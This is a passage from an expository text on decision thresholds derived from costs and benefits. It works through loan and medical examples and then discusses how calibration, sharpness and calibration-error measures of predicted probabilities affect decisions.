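The threshold t depends only on the ratio of C to B, and it is 0.5 only when the two are equal. If a default cost 300 instead of 400, t would fall to 300/400 = 0.75. If it cost 600, t would rise to 600/700, or about 0.857, so a bank facing that loss would refuse an applicant with p = 0.85. The same formula applies to Höltgen's umbrella. Carrying it is better by 3 when it rains and worse by 1 when it stays dry, so t = 1/4.

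The threshold also depends on what else the bank could do with the money. If it could earn 30 elsewhere, both entries for refusing become 30, so B falls to 70, C rises to 430, and t rises to 0.86.

The threshold does not show how much is at stake. The expected gain from acting is (B + C) × (p − t). For the loan, this is 500 × (p − 0.8), which is 25 at p = 0.85 and 95 at p = 0.99. Doubling both B and C doubles these gains but leaves t unchanged.

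### Treating without a certain diagnosis

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975, for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient and has no further test to order. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate their result in *The threshold model revisited*. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where the benefit B is the utility that treatment gains for a patient with the disease and the harm H is the utility it loses for a patient without it. This is the loan formula with H in place of C. The model assumes that the utilities do not depend on the probability, which is false when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent.

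Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe harm, which they estimate at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer that is detected and treated, 5% for needless surgery on a benign tumour, and 0% for a benign tumour left alone. The benefit of treating a cancer is therefore B = 95 − 15 = 80, the harm of needless surgery is C = 5, and the threshold for surgery is t = 5/85, or about 6%.

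In the same data, a cut-off of 31% produces the fewest errors. For 1,000 such women, of whom about 410 have cancer, the published error rates imply that doctors using this cut-off would miss about 49 cancers and operate needlessly on about 89 women. A cut-off of 6% would reduce the missed cancers to about 8 but increase the needless operations to about 230. That is 100 more errors, but by these estimates of harm, about 26 fewer women would die or be severely harmed.

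The 6% threshold is only as reliable as the four cost estimates behind it, and Wynants and colleagues stress that reliable estimates are rare. They also expect the threshold to vary with the setting. It should be higher for invasive surgery than for an MRI scan, and higher where waiting lists are long, because each needless referral then also delays a patient who needs care.

### A third option: test first

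Often the decision maker can also find out more before choosing whether to act. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). When a test is available, two thresholds replace the single one. Below the lower one, the *testing threshold*, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and follow the result.

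The loan shows where the two numbers come from. Suppose that for a fee of 5 the bank can order a background check, which 80% of the applicants who would repay pass and 80% of those who would default fail. If the bank orders the check and lends only to applicants who pass, its expected utility is

p × 0.8 × 100 − (1 − p) × 0.2 × 400 − 5 = 160p − 85

Checking first has an expected utility of 160p − 85, which is above 0, the utility of refusing outright, when p is above 85/160, or about 0.53. Lending without a check has an expected utility of 500p − 400, which is higher than that of checking first when p is above 315/340, or about 0.93. For an applicant with p = 0.85, which is between these thresholds, checking first has an expected utility of 51, compared with 25 for lending straight away.

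Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the general formulas. Let Se be the *sensitivity*, the share of Y = 1 cases with a positive result, Sp the *specificity*, the share of Y = 0 cases with a negative result, and k the cost of the test, including any harm it does:

Lower threshold = ((1 − Sp) × C + k) / ((1 − Sp) × C + Se × B)

Upper threshold = (Sp × C − k) / (Sp × C + (1 − Se) × B)

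A more expensive test raises the lower threshold and reduces the upper one, so fewer cases are worth testing. The test is worth most when p equals t, because acting and not acting then have equal expected utility. For the loan, that maximum is 48, so the check is never worth ordering if it costs the bank more than that.

Even an accurate test has no value if its result cannot change the decision. In an example published by the National Academies Press, a patient's probability of disease is 0.98 after an abnormal exercise test and 0.76 after a normal one. A doctor whose treatment threshold is below 0.76 would treat in either case and can skip the test. A new test can also change what doctors should do for patients they used to treat immediately. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes that where malaria is common and no test is available, fever alone justifies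 treating a child. Once a rapid test exists, the doctor first has to decide whether to use it.

The range between the two thresholds can be wide. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports a treatment threshold of 29.1% for clinically unstable outpatients who have HIV and may have tuberculosis. With a rapid molecular test available, the two thresholds are 0.92% and 77%, so the doctor should test nearly every patient whose diagnosis is in real doubt.

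### The same cut-off in machine learning

Programs that learn to classify usually aim to make as few errors as possible, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the threshold for such programs from a table of costs and considered how to make them use it. One common method is to multiply the number of Y = 0 cases in the training data by t/(1 − t), which changes the threshold from 0.5 to t. For the loan, where t = 0.8, this means counting every past default four times. An applicant whose true odds of repaying are 4 to 1 then appears to have even odds, so the program's threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.8.

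Elkan proved that the formula is correct but recommended a different method. He argued that for Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, two standard families of programs, rebalancing the data has little effect on what the program learns. He advised modellers to train on the data as they are, estimate p, and then apply the threshold explicitly. If the cost of a default changes, the bank can then move the cut-off without retraining the model. Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, now has a tool that tunes the threshold to given gains and costs.

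Elkan also warned against measuring a table's entries from different starting points. The table supplied with a well-known German credit dataset gives a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing one who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whatever the customer would have done. If the bank lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each, it gains 1 and loses 5, for a total of −4. If it lends to four good customers instead, it gains 4. These results differ by 8, but the table's total costs for them, 6 and 0, differ by only 6.

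The flawed table, with C = 5 and B = 1, still gives t = 5/6, the same threshold as the true cash flows. The thresholds match because measuring each entry against the best decision for that type of customer shifts both entries in a column by the same amount, and the threshold depends only on differences within columns. The mistake therefore does not affect who gets a loan, but it distorts comparisons between sets of applicants with different numbers of good customers.

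### Scoring a model by its decisions

The threshold also provides a way to judge whether a model is worth using. Compared with doing nothing, a model's decisions gain B for every case in which the decision maker rightly acts (a *true positive*) and lose C for every case in which the decision maker wrongly acts (a *false positive*). Dividing the total by B and by the number of people, n, gives the *net benefit*:

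Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

The last factor equals C/B, because t = C/(C + B). Net benefit is therefore the average gain in expected utility, with one true positive as the unit. According to Böttcher and Felder, Charles Sanders Peirce used the same calculation in 1884 to find the average profit from tornado forecasts.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) applied the ADNEX model to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. At a threshold of 10%, which counts a missed cancer as nine times as bad as needless advanced surgery, the model selected 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones for advanced surgery. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or about 0.443, compared with about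 0.428 for giving all 894 women advanced surgery. Compared with operating on everyone in this way, using the model misses 20 cancers but spares 296 women needless advanced surgery. At nine to one, sparing those 296 women is worth finding about 33 cancers, which outweighs the 20 missed.

The calculation so far uses one threshold, and doctors may not agree on one. *Decision curve analysis*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), repeats it for a range of thresholds and plots the results. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a hypothetical group of men with raised levels of a prostate cancer marker, 10% of whom have a dangerous cancer. A second test detects 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. The net benefit per 100 men is as follows:

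| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy after a positive test | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 5.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| **10%** | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| **20%** | −12.5 | 1.8 | 0 |

A doctor with a threshold of 5% should ignore the test and biopsy everyone, because the test misses too many cancers. At about 7%, using the test and biopsying everyone are equally good. At 10% or 20%, using the test is better than biopsying everyone or no one. No measure of accuracy alone could show this, because the test is equally accurate in all three rows.

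Net benefit in this form leaves out the burden of using the model. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients the doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect, and subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If the answer for ADNEX were 50 women, the deduction would be 0.02, more than the model's advantage of 0.014 over advanced surgery for everyone. ADNEX relies mainly on ultrasound, which is very safe, so the deduction is probably far smaller. For a model that required an invasive procedure, the deduction might be larger than the advantage.

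### When the stakes differ between people

A single threshold is right for everyone only if B and C stand in the same ratio for everyone. Four applicants for loans of 400 show what happens when they do not:

| Applicant | p | Gain if repaid (B) | Loss on default (C) | Threshold (t) | Expected gain from lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 0.95 | 20 | 400 | 0.952 | −1 |
| **Ben** | 0.85 | 200 | 400 | 0.667 | 110 |
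| **Cleo** | 0.90 | 100 | 400 | 0.800 | 50 |
| **Dan** | 0.95 | 100 | 400 | 0.800 | 75 |

The bank should refuse Ana and lend to Ben, although Ana is more likely to repay. A bank that used 0.8 for everybody would lend to Ana as well. If it used the average of the four thresholds, about 0.805, it would make the same mistake.

The gains in the table correspond to interest rates of 5%, 50% and 25%. If the lender loses the whole loan in a default, the threshold is 1/(1 + z), where z is the interest rate. The size of the loan cancels out.

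When some costs are fixed, the threshold also depends on the size of the transaction. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should approve a $50 payment if the probability that it is legitimate is above 0.77, but for a $1,000 payment the threshold is 0.96. If the bank is 90% sure that a payment is legitimate, it should therefore approve it for $50 but refuse it for $1,000.

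In medicine, Böttcher and Felder point out that Pauker and Kassirer assumed B and C were the same for all patients. Böttcher and Felder instead give each patient their own threshold and recommend treatment when the patient's probability of disease is above it. Each threshold depends on what is at stake for that patient, unlike thresholds set for whole social groups to satisfy a fairness constraint.

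The decision maker may not know the stakes in advance either. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, notes that in many applications both the costs and the probabilities for a new case have to be estimated. When the stakes are amounts of money that add up, an average is enough. If a default is equally likely to lose 200 or 600, the bank should use 400, which gives a threshold of 0.8. It should not average the two thresholds, 0.667 and 0.857, because the result, 0.762, would allow loans with a negative expected value.

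### When places are limited

The threshold rule approves everyone above t, but the bank may not have enough money for them all. If it can make only two of the four loans, it should choose the applicants with the highest expected gains, Ben and Dan, for a total of 185. Choosing the two with the highest p, Ana and Dan, would give a total of 74.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, prove that ranking by expected gain is best, even if the decision maker doesn't know exactly how many places there will be. One of their examples is a bank whose fraud team can investigate only some suspicious transactions each day. The proof shows that if any case is ahead of one with a larger expected gain, swapping them gives the larger gain the better chance of being realised, so the total expected gain cannot fall. The bank should still leave a place empty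 if the next case has a negative expected gain. If a bank's loans differed in size and money was the limit, it would have to consider the expected gain per unit lent.

When everyone has the same stakes, ranking by expected gain is the same as ranking by p, and the shortage raises the cut-off. If lending to the next applicant would bring an expected gain of 50, a loan must have an expected gain above 50 to be chosen instead, which requires p above 0.9 rather than 0.8. A shortage also reduces what a model can achieve. A hospital may correctly identify ten patients who need intensive care but have only three beds. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers therefore show how to calculate the net benefit achievable with the resources available.

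Training a standard classifier gives equal weight to the accuracy of every probability, including those of cases that nobody will have time to handle. Vanderschueren and colleagues instead trained models to rank the most promising cases correctly, and these earned a higher expected profit than standard classifiers across a variety of datasets. But the bank still needs a probability to decide whether the last case chosen is worth acting on, because a ranking alone does not show this.

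### When losses compound

Ranking and thresholds both rely on the assumption that utilities add up. In the earlier example, a bank has capital of 30,000 and its borrowers all work at one factory, which has an 85% chance of staying open. If the factory closes, 75 loans lose the whole 30,000, and a 76th makes the bank insolvent, which we assume costs a further 100,000.

For each of the first 75 loans, C is 400 and t is 0.8, so the bank lends. For the 76th, C is 100,400 and t is about 0.999, so the bank should refuse. The 76th applicant has the same p as the others and wants the same loan. C is higher because of the loans the bank has already made, which are not included in a utility table for a single applicant.

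The bank can instead assign utilities to whole pools of loans, which doesn't require a risk-averse alternative to expected utility. A simpler method is to limit lending to any one employer and use the ordinary threshold below that limit, where the losses are additive.

### Where the utilities come from

A bank can take most of its utilities from its accounts, but a hospital has to combine health and money, often by measuring health in *quality-adjusted life years*, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. In Böttcher and Felder's version, the benefit of treating an ill patient, B, is the value of the years gained minus the cost of the treatment. The loss from treating a healthy patient, C, is the value of the years lost plus the same cost. Suppose a year is worth 50,000, and treatment gives an ill patient one extra year but takes a tenth of a year from a healthy one. If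 the treatment is free, the threshold t is 5,000/55,000, or 9%. If it costs 5,000, B falls to 45,000, C rises to 10,000, and t doubles to 18%.

Another approach is to ask doctors or patients for the ratio. In the example from Vickers and colleagues, a doctor would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. This gives a threshold of 10% and implies that missing such a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since nine of the ten biopsies would be unnecessary. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

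Different methods can produce very different answers. De Rooij and colleagues compare studies that asked health workers for their tuberculosis threshold and also calculated one from the harms of the disease and of its treatment:

| Study | Health workers | Stated threshold | Calculated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rwanda** | 28 | 52.5% | 2.7% to 11.9% |
| **India, Pakistan and Bangladesh** | 242 | 25% | 2.0% to 5.9% |

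A doctor with a treatment threshold of 2.7% accepts treating about 36 people without tuberculosis for each person who has it, while a doctor with a threshold of 52.5% accepts treating fewer than one.

Doctors may mind the harm they cause by treating more than the harm they allow by not treating, but this proposed explanation accounts for at most part of the gap between stated and calculated thresholds. Adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the Rwandan figure from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below 52.5%, and lowered the South Asian figure from 2.9% to 2.0%. De Rooij and colleagues note that the thresholds were similar whether the calculation used the health workers' own estimates of the harms or published ones, and suggest that the gap arises when people combine these harms into a threshold. If so, a threshold that someone states offhand is weak evidence of what that person values.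 But the calculated figure isn't automatically right either, because the formula may omit things that doctors have good reason to consider, such as pressure on clinics.

The decision also depends on whose utilities go into the table. Wynants and colleagues report that physicians' judgements tend to differ from those of patients, and hold that the patients' views matter more. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's view as a weight on the harm of treatment relative to that of the disease. In their formula, doubling this weight doubles the threshold.

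### When the utilities are disputed

A decision maker who cannot settle on exact utilities can check which decisions depend on them. Suppose the bank's managers disagree about whether a default costs 300 or 600. The threshold is 0.75 if it costs 300 and about 0.857 if it costs 600. Either way, the bank should lend to applicants whose probability of repayment is above both thresholds and refuse those below both, so the disagreement only affects decisions about the applicants in between.

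A moderate error in the threshold also costs the bank little per applicant. Suppose a default costs 400, so the correct threshold is a 0.8 probability of repayment. If the bank uses 0.857 instead, it wrongly refuses applicants between 0.8 and 0.857 and gives up an expected gain of at most 29 on each. If it uses 0.75, it wrongly accepts applicants between 0.75 and 0.8 and loses at most an expected 25 on each. These amounts are small compared with the 400 lost on a single default, but they add up if many applicants fall between the correct threshold and the one the bank uses.

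Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. At 5%, a clinician accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each cancer treated. At 40%, the limit is three for every two cancers. Throughout that range, the model had a higher net benefit than giving everyone or no one the advanced operation, so clinicians can agree to use it even if they choose different thresholds.

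One clinician would recommend advanced surgery for a woman with a 20% predicted risk of cancer and another would not, even though both understand the prediction. More data on tumours would not resolve this disagreement, because they weigh a missed cancer against needless surgery differently. When there is time for discussion, Wynants and colleagues favour telling the patient her estimated risk instead of giving her a label such as "high risk", so that she can set her own threshold.

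## How good must the predicted probability be?

A patient who sets her own threshold still depends on someone else for the probability. Suppose she hears that her risk of cancer is 20%, but only 5% of women with that predicted risk turn out to have cancer. With a threshold of 6%, she will choose an operation that she should have declined, even though her utilities and arithmetic are right. Predictions are safe to act on only if they are calibrated, or nearly so, but they do not have to be perfect.

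### Acting as if the prediction were true

A predictor is any method that assigns a probability to each person. It is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability v it assigns, a fraction v of the people assigned that probability have Y = 1: P(Y = 1 | p = v) = v.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) states a theorem that goes back to work by Foster and Vohra in the 1990s. If p is calibrated, then for every utility table, no rule mapping p to a decision has a higher average utility than treating p as the true probability and choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Conversely, if treating p as true is the best rule for every possible decision problem, then p is calibrated.

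A rule that uses only the predicted probability p has to treat all applicants with p = 0.85 alike, so the bank can lend to all of them or to none. Calibration means that 85% of them repay, so lending brings in 25 per loan on average, and refusing brings in 0. The bank's calculation with p therefore compares the actual averages. The same is true at every other value of p, so no other rule that uses only p can do better.

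For the converse, Gopalan and Hu imagine someone who must name a number a between 0 and 1 and then receives 1 − (a − Y)². The average payoff is highest when a is the actual frequency f of Y = 1. Naming p instead lowers the average payoff by (p − f)², which is zero only if p equals f.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) divides the benefit of calibration into two guarantees. "No surprises" means the decision maker receives the average utility they expected. Höltgen's result on total utility establishes this for a finite set of cases. "No regrets" means no other way of using the predictions would have done better. Both guarantees concern decisions based on p alone. A loan officer who also knows that an applicant has just lost a job may do better by refusing the loan, even if p is 0.85 and perfectly calibrated.

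### What miscalibration costs

Now suppose that only 75% of the applicants with a predicted probability of 0.85 repay. The bank expects to gain 25 per loan, but it receives 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400 = −25. Refusing them all would have brought in 0, so the error costs the bank 25 per applicant. Other errors of similar size cost it nothing:

| Predicted probability | Share who repay | Bank's decision | Expected result | Actual result | Best possible result | Cost of the error |
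|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.85** | 0.75 | Lend | 25 | −25 | 0 | 25 |
| **0.85** | 0.82 | Lend | 25 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **0.85** | 0.95 | Lend | 25 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| **0.75** | 0.85 | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

An error changes the decision only if the threshold t lies between the predicted probability and the actual frequency f. It then costs (B + C) × |f − t|, which is 500 × 0.05 = 25 in the top row. When 82% or 95% repay, the bank's profit differs from what it expected, but its decision is still the right one.

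Averaged over all applicants, this cost is the loss from trusting the predictions instead of using the best rule based on p. If a tenth of the applicants have p = 0.85 and the other predictions are calibrated, the loss is 2.5 per applicant. The loss depends on the utility table. A bank that earned only 71 on a repaid loan, for example, would have a threshold of about 0.849. It would lend at p = 0.85, expecting almost no gain, but would lose about 47 per loan on average. A company that sells predictions to many customers does not know their thresholds, so it needs to know the worst case. The *calibration decision loss*, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the largest such loss in any decision problem with utilities between 0 and 1.

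A more common measure is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency. Gopalan and Hu show that the calibration decision loss is at most twice this error and at least its square. The range is wide because the loss also depends on where the errors fall. Suppose every prediction is 0.05 too high. If all applicants have a predicted probability just above 0.8, the bank lends to everyone and loses an average of about 25 per applicant. If the predictions are spread evenly from 0.05 to 1, the bank makes the wrong decision only for those between 0.8 and 0.85, and loses an average of about 0.66 per applicant.

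### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose half of all applicants repay with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.55. A predictor that does not distinguish the two halves gives everyone 0.75. This prediction is calibrated, since 75% of applicants repay, but it is below the bank's threshold. The bank therefore refuses everyone and earns nothing. With a predictor that distinguishes the halves, the bank lends only to the better half and gains an average of 95 − 20 = 75 per loan, or 37.5 per applicant.

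If the bank knows only the probability of 0.75, refusing is the best it can do, so this does not contradict the theorem. But a predictor that gives everyone the overall average is always calibrated, so calibration cannot be the only standard. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) uses the same kind of predictor to distinguish calibration from accuracy.

Statisticians call the missing quality *sharpness* or *informativeness*. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, depends on both calibration and sharpness. It is 0.1875 for the predictor that gives everyone 0.75 and 0.1475 for the one that separates the halves. Both predictors are calibrated, so the whole improvement of 0.04 comes from sharpness. The two aims can conflict because, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* notes, calibration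 is harder to achieve when the predictions are more informative.

### Which predictor is worth more?

The value of extra information depends on the threshold. A bank with a threshold of 0.5 would lend to both halves anyway, so separating them would be worth nothing to it. For calibrated predictors, there is a simple way to find the value at any threshold. Let S(t) be the average amount by which the predictions fall short of t, counting predictions above t as zero. The gain from replacing one calibrated predictor with another is

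Gain per applicant = (B + C) × (S(t) of the new predictor − S(t) of the old one)

At t = 0.8, the constant prediction of 0.75 falls short by 0.05. With the halves separated, the predictions of 0.55 fall short by 0.25 and the others don't fall short, so the average shortfall is 0.125. The gain is 500 × (0.125 − 0.05) = 37.5, as before. The formula works because calibrated predictors for the same people have the same average prediction. A predictor that goes further below t for some people must therefore go further above t for others, and the profit comes from lending to those others.

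*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines the *informativeness gap* as the largest advantage one predictor has over another across all decision problems, with utilities on a common scale. For calibrated predictors, the paper proves that this gap is twice the largest difference in S(t). In the loan example, the difference is largest at t = 0.75. A bank with that threshold and the same total stakes of 500 would gain 50 per applicant.

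If one calibrated predictor's S(t) is at least as high as another's at every threshold, the first is at least as useful to everyone. David Blackwell described this ordering in the early 1950s, and it leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose one predictor gives 20% of applicants a 0.9 probability of repaying and the rest 0.4, while another gives 20% a probability of 0.1 and the rest 0.6. A lender with a threshold of 0.8 benefits only from the first, which picks out the good risks, while a lender with a threshold of 0.3 benefits only from the second, which picks out the bad risks.

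A miscalibrated predictor can be more useful than a calibrated one. Feng and colleagues compare two weather forecasters. The first always gives the long-run 50% chance of rain. The second gives a 100% chance on 99% of rainy days and a 0% chance on 99% of dry days. On the remaining days, the second gives 49% when the frequency of rain is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. Those forecasts are miscalibrated, yet no one would do worse on average by using the second forecaster instead of the first.

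Information does not always make up for miscalibration, though. Suppose half the applicants repay 78% of the time and half 72%, and a predictor exaggerates the difference by giving them 0.9 and 0.6. The bank lends to the better half and loses an average of 10 on each loan. If it had used an uninformative predictor that gives everyone 0.75, it would have refused them all and lost nothing. A provider choosing between models therefore has to weigh both informativeness and calibration. Feng and colleagues extend the informativeness gap to miscalibrated predictors and apply it to language models that forecast the weather and Bitcoin. They find that the extended gap is a better guide to usefulness in decisions than the Brier score or the expected calibration error.

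### Checking calibration from a limited record

A bank can judge calibration only from the applicants in its records, and many models give almost every applicant a different probability. If only one past applicant had p = 0.8513, the share of applicants at that value who repaid is either 0 or 1.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that no measure can both limit the loss of everyone who acts on the exact predictions and come out near zero on large samples from a calibrated predictor. They take a perfectly calibrated predictor whose values are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a finite sample, no two predictions are the same, so with hindsight one could replace each prediction with the outcome that followed it. The calibration decision loss measured on the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although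 the true loss is zero.

The expected calibration error is also very sensitive to tiny changes in the predictions. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, there are two equally common types of case, one where Y is always 1 and one where it never is. Predicting 0.5 for both gives an error of 0. Changing the predictions to 0.501 for the first type and 0.499 for the second raises the error to 0.499, even though both predictions are now closer to the truth. Sorting the predictions into bins of equal width does not solve the problem, because the error then depends on the number of bins. It disappears with an odd number, which puts both predictions in the middle bin, and comes back with an even number, which separates them.

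The *smooth calibration error* avoids these jumps by treating nearby predictions alike. According to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), it can be computed by linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and estimated to within ε from about 1/ε² cases. But decisions can still be bad when this error is small. Suppose half the cases always have Y = 1 and receive a prediction of 0.499, while the other half never do and receive 0.501. These predictions are very close to 0.5, which would be calibrated, yet someone with a threshold of 0.5 gets every decision wrong.

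*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) analyses the remedy of adding a little random noise to each prediction before acting on it. In this example, the noise makes about half the decisions right, as one would expect from predictions near 0.5. The remaining loss, compared with using a nearby calibrated predictor, is of the order of the square root of the smooth calibration error. An error of 0.01 can therefore still mean a loss of around 0.1 when utilities differ by about 1.

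Another approach protects the decision maker only against certain regrets. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) propose the *cutoff calibration error*, which checks calibration over intervals. For example, among applicants with predicted probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9, it compares the number who repay with the sum of those probabilities. A small error limits what anyone could gain by revising the predictions without changing their order. For a bank with a single threshold, such revisions amount to moving the cut-off up or down, so the guarantee covers a misplaced cut-off, the mistake the bank is most likely to make.

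*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* shows that revisions can be checked with a reasonable amount of data if they keep the predictions in the same order or cross any given threshold only a limited number of times. Revisions that are only required to be smooth cannot be checked with any finite sample. *Isotonic regression* is a standard recalibration method that merges neighbouring groups of predictions until the actual frequencies rise with the predicted ones. The paper also shows that, with enough data, predictions revised this way serve every decision maker almost as well as the best order-preserving revision for that person's utilities.

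Bairaktari and colleagues keep the protection against all regrets but have the decision maker round the prediction before acting on it. An older version of this idea sorts T past cases into about ∛T bins (100 bins for a million cases), and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/∛T. Their new measure, *soft-binned calibration decision loss*, comes close to the fastest possible rate. The drawback is that the bank must treat applicants the same if their predictions round to the same value.

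All these results assume that the recorded cases are a random sample of the cases to come. They also require a recorded outcome for each case, which a bank does not have for the applicants it refused.

### When a forecast is only partly calibrated

Predictions often pass some tests of calibration and fail others, or nobody has checked. For these cases, *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cautious approach. The decision maker considers every pattern of actual frequencies consistent with the tests the predictions have passed, and chooses the decision rule whose worst average utility across these patterns is highest. If the predictions have passed no tests, this is the maximin rule, and the bank never lends. If they are fully calibrated, only one pattern is possible, and the bank acts on the predictions as usual.

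Between these extremes, the best cautious rule switches abruptly to acting on the prediction. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this happens once the predictions pass one test for each available decision, a condition called *decision calibration*. The bank's two tests are that the average predicted probability must equal the share who repay, both among applicants above 0.8 and among those below 0.8.

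The tests fix the average repayment rate of the applicants the bank lends to, so the bank's average profit is the same under every pattern that remains possible. One of these patterns is that every prediction is exactly right, and no other rule does better under that pattern, so no other rule can have a better worst case.

Decision-calibrated predictions can still lead to decisions the bank would regret. Suppose it lends to two equally large groups, with predicted repayment probabilities of 0.82 and 0.94, and 76% of the first group and 100% of the second repay. The average prediction and the overall repayment rate are both 0.88, so the bank earns the 40 per loan it expected. It would have earned more by refusing the first group, on whom it loses an average of 20 per loan, but it could not have learned this from the two tests.

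If the bank knows only that the average prediction is right within certain bins, the cautious rule treats everyone in a bin as having the bin's average probability. If applicants with predictions between 0.75 and 0.85 average 0.79, the bank refuses them all, including one with a prediction of 0.84. If it knows only that the overall average is right, it makes the same decision for everyone.

Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious rule on predictions from small neural networks. Training of the usual kind, which minimises squared error, makes a network's errors roughly uncorrelated with its predictions, and the rule relied on this property alone. One network predicted daily bicycle hire, for a choice between three staffing levels. The other predicted house values in California, for a choice between three levels of investment. The average utilities were as follows:

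| Dataset | Test conditions | Acting on the prediction | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bicycle hire** | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| **Bicycle hire** | Worst for acting on the prediction | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| **Bicycle hire** | Worst for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| **House values** | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| **House values** | Worst for acting on the prediction | 0.155 | 0.166 |
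| **House values** | Worst for the cautious rule | 0.160 | 0.164 |

For bicycle hire, the cautious rule loses 0.011 in utility in ordinary conditions and gains 0.019 in the conditions worst for acting on the prediction. If those were the only two possibilities, someone maximising expected utility would choose the cautious rule only if the bad conditions had a probability above about 37%. For house values, the figure is 45%. These thresholds are high, since the researchers did not observe the bad conditions but constructed them to do as much damage as possible. They also chose the utilities. The theory assumes that the predictions pass their tests exactly, that there are finitely many options, and that the decision maker cares only about average utility.

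An agent can also be cautious about the outcome rather than the forecast. Simeone describes one who cares about the utility they can count on with, say, 90% probability. This agent takes a set of outcomes that contains the true one with 90% probability and chooses the option with the best worst case in that set, so they don't need an exact p. A bank that decides this way refuses the loan at p = 0.85, because the set must include default. It lends when p is 0.9 or higher, because the set can then contain only repayment. The threshold is 0.9 whether a default costs 400 or 4,000, which is hard to defend for a lender who has to cover the losses.

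### The dispute over what calibration is worth

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) argues that researchers make too much of calibration. Perdomo and Recht accept that it helps people communicate, because a calibrated "30% chance" means the same thing to everyone who hears it. But they write that "beyond this property of shared interpretation, calibration doesn't mean much". Their example is a random string with equal numbers of ones and zeros, where predicting 1/2 every time is calibrated but doesn't help anyone guess the next digit.

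They also show that calibration requires little knowledge. In *defensive forecasting*, an algorithm tracks its past errors and chooses each new forecast so that its forecasts stay close to calibrated whatever happens. It can do this for rain without knowing anything about the weather. A related method forecasts a level that the outcome should stay below on, say, 90% of days. It meets that target by switching between the highest and lowest possible values, without even looking at the outcomes.

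Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, agree that such methods do not really predict anything, and suggest the name "backcasting". But they see calibration as useful in practice because it lets a business divide its work. One team can choose the model, and another can treat the forecasts as probabilities and decide what to do, without either needing to understand the other's job.

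Höltgen replies to Perdomo and Recht in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. He points out that acting on calibrated predictions does better than doing the opposite, even if the predictions only match the overall average. Of two predictors that separate cases equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. Calibration also lets people foresee the results of different policies and choose between them. He accepts that calibration is not enough, and notes that defensive methods often predict little more than the average.

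The loan examples support Höltgen on the value of calibration for decisions. A bank whose applicants repay as unpredictably as coin tosses learns from a calibrated 0.5 that it should refuse them, which saves it 150 per loan compared with lending to them all, so calibration is useful for more than communication. But the random string shows that a calibrated predictor may contain no information about individuals, and Perdomo and Recht are also right that no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past.

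### One person, several probabilities

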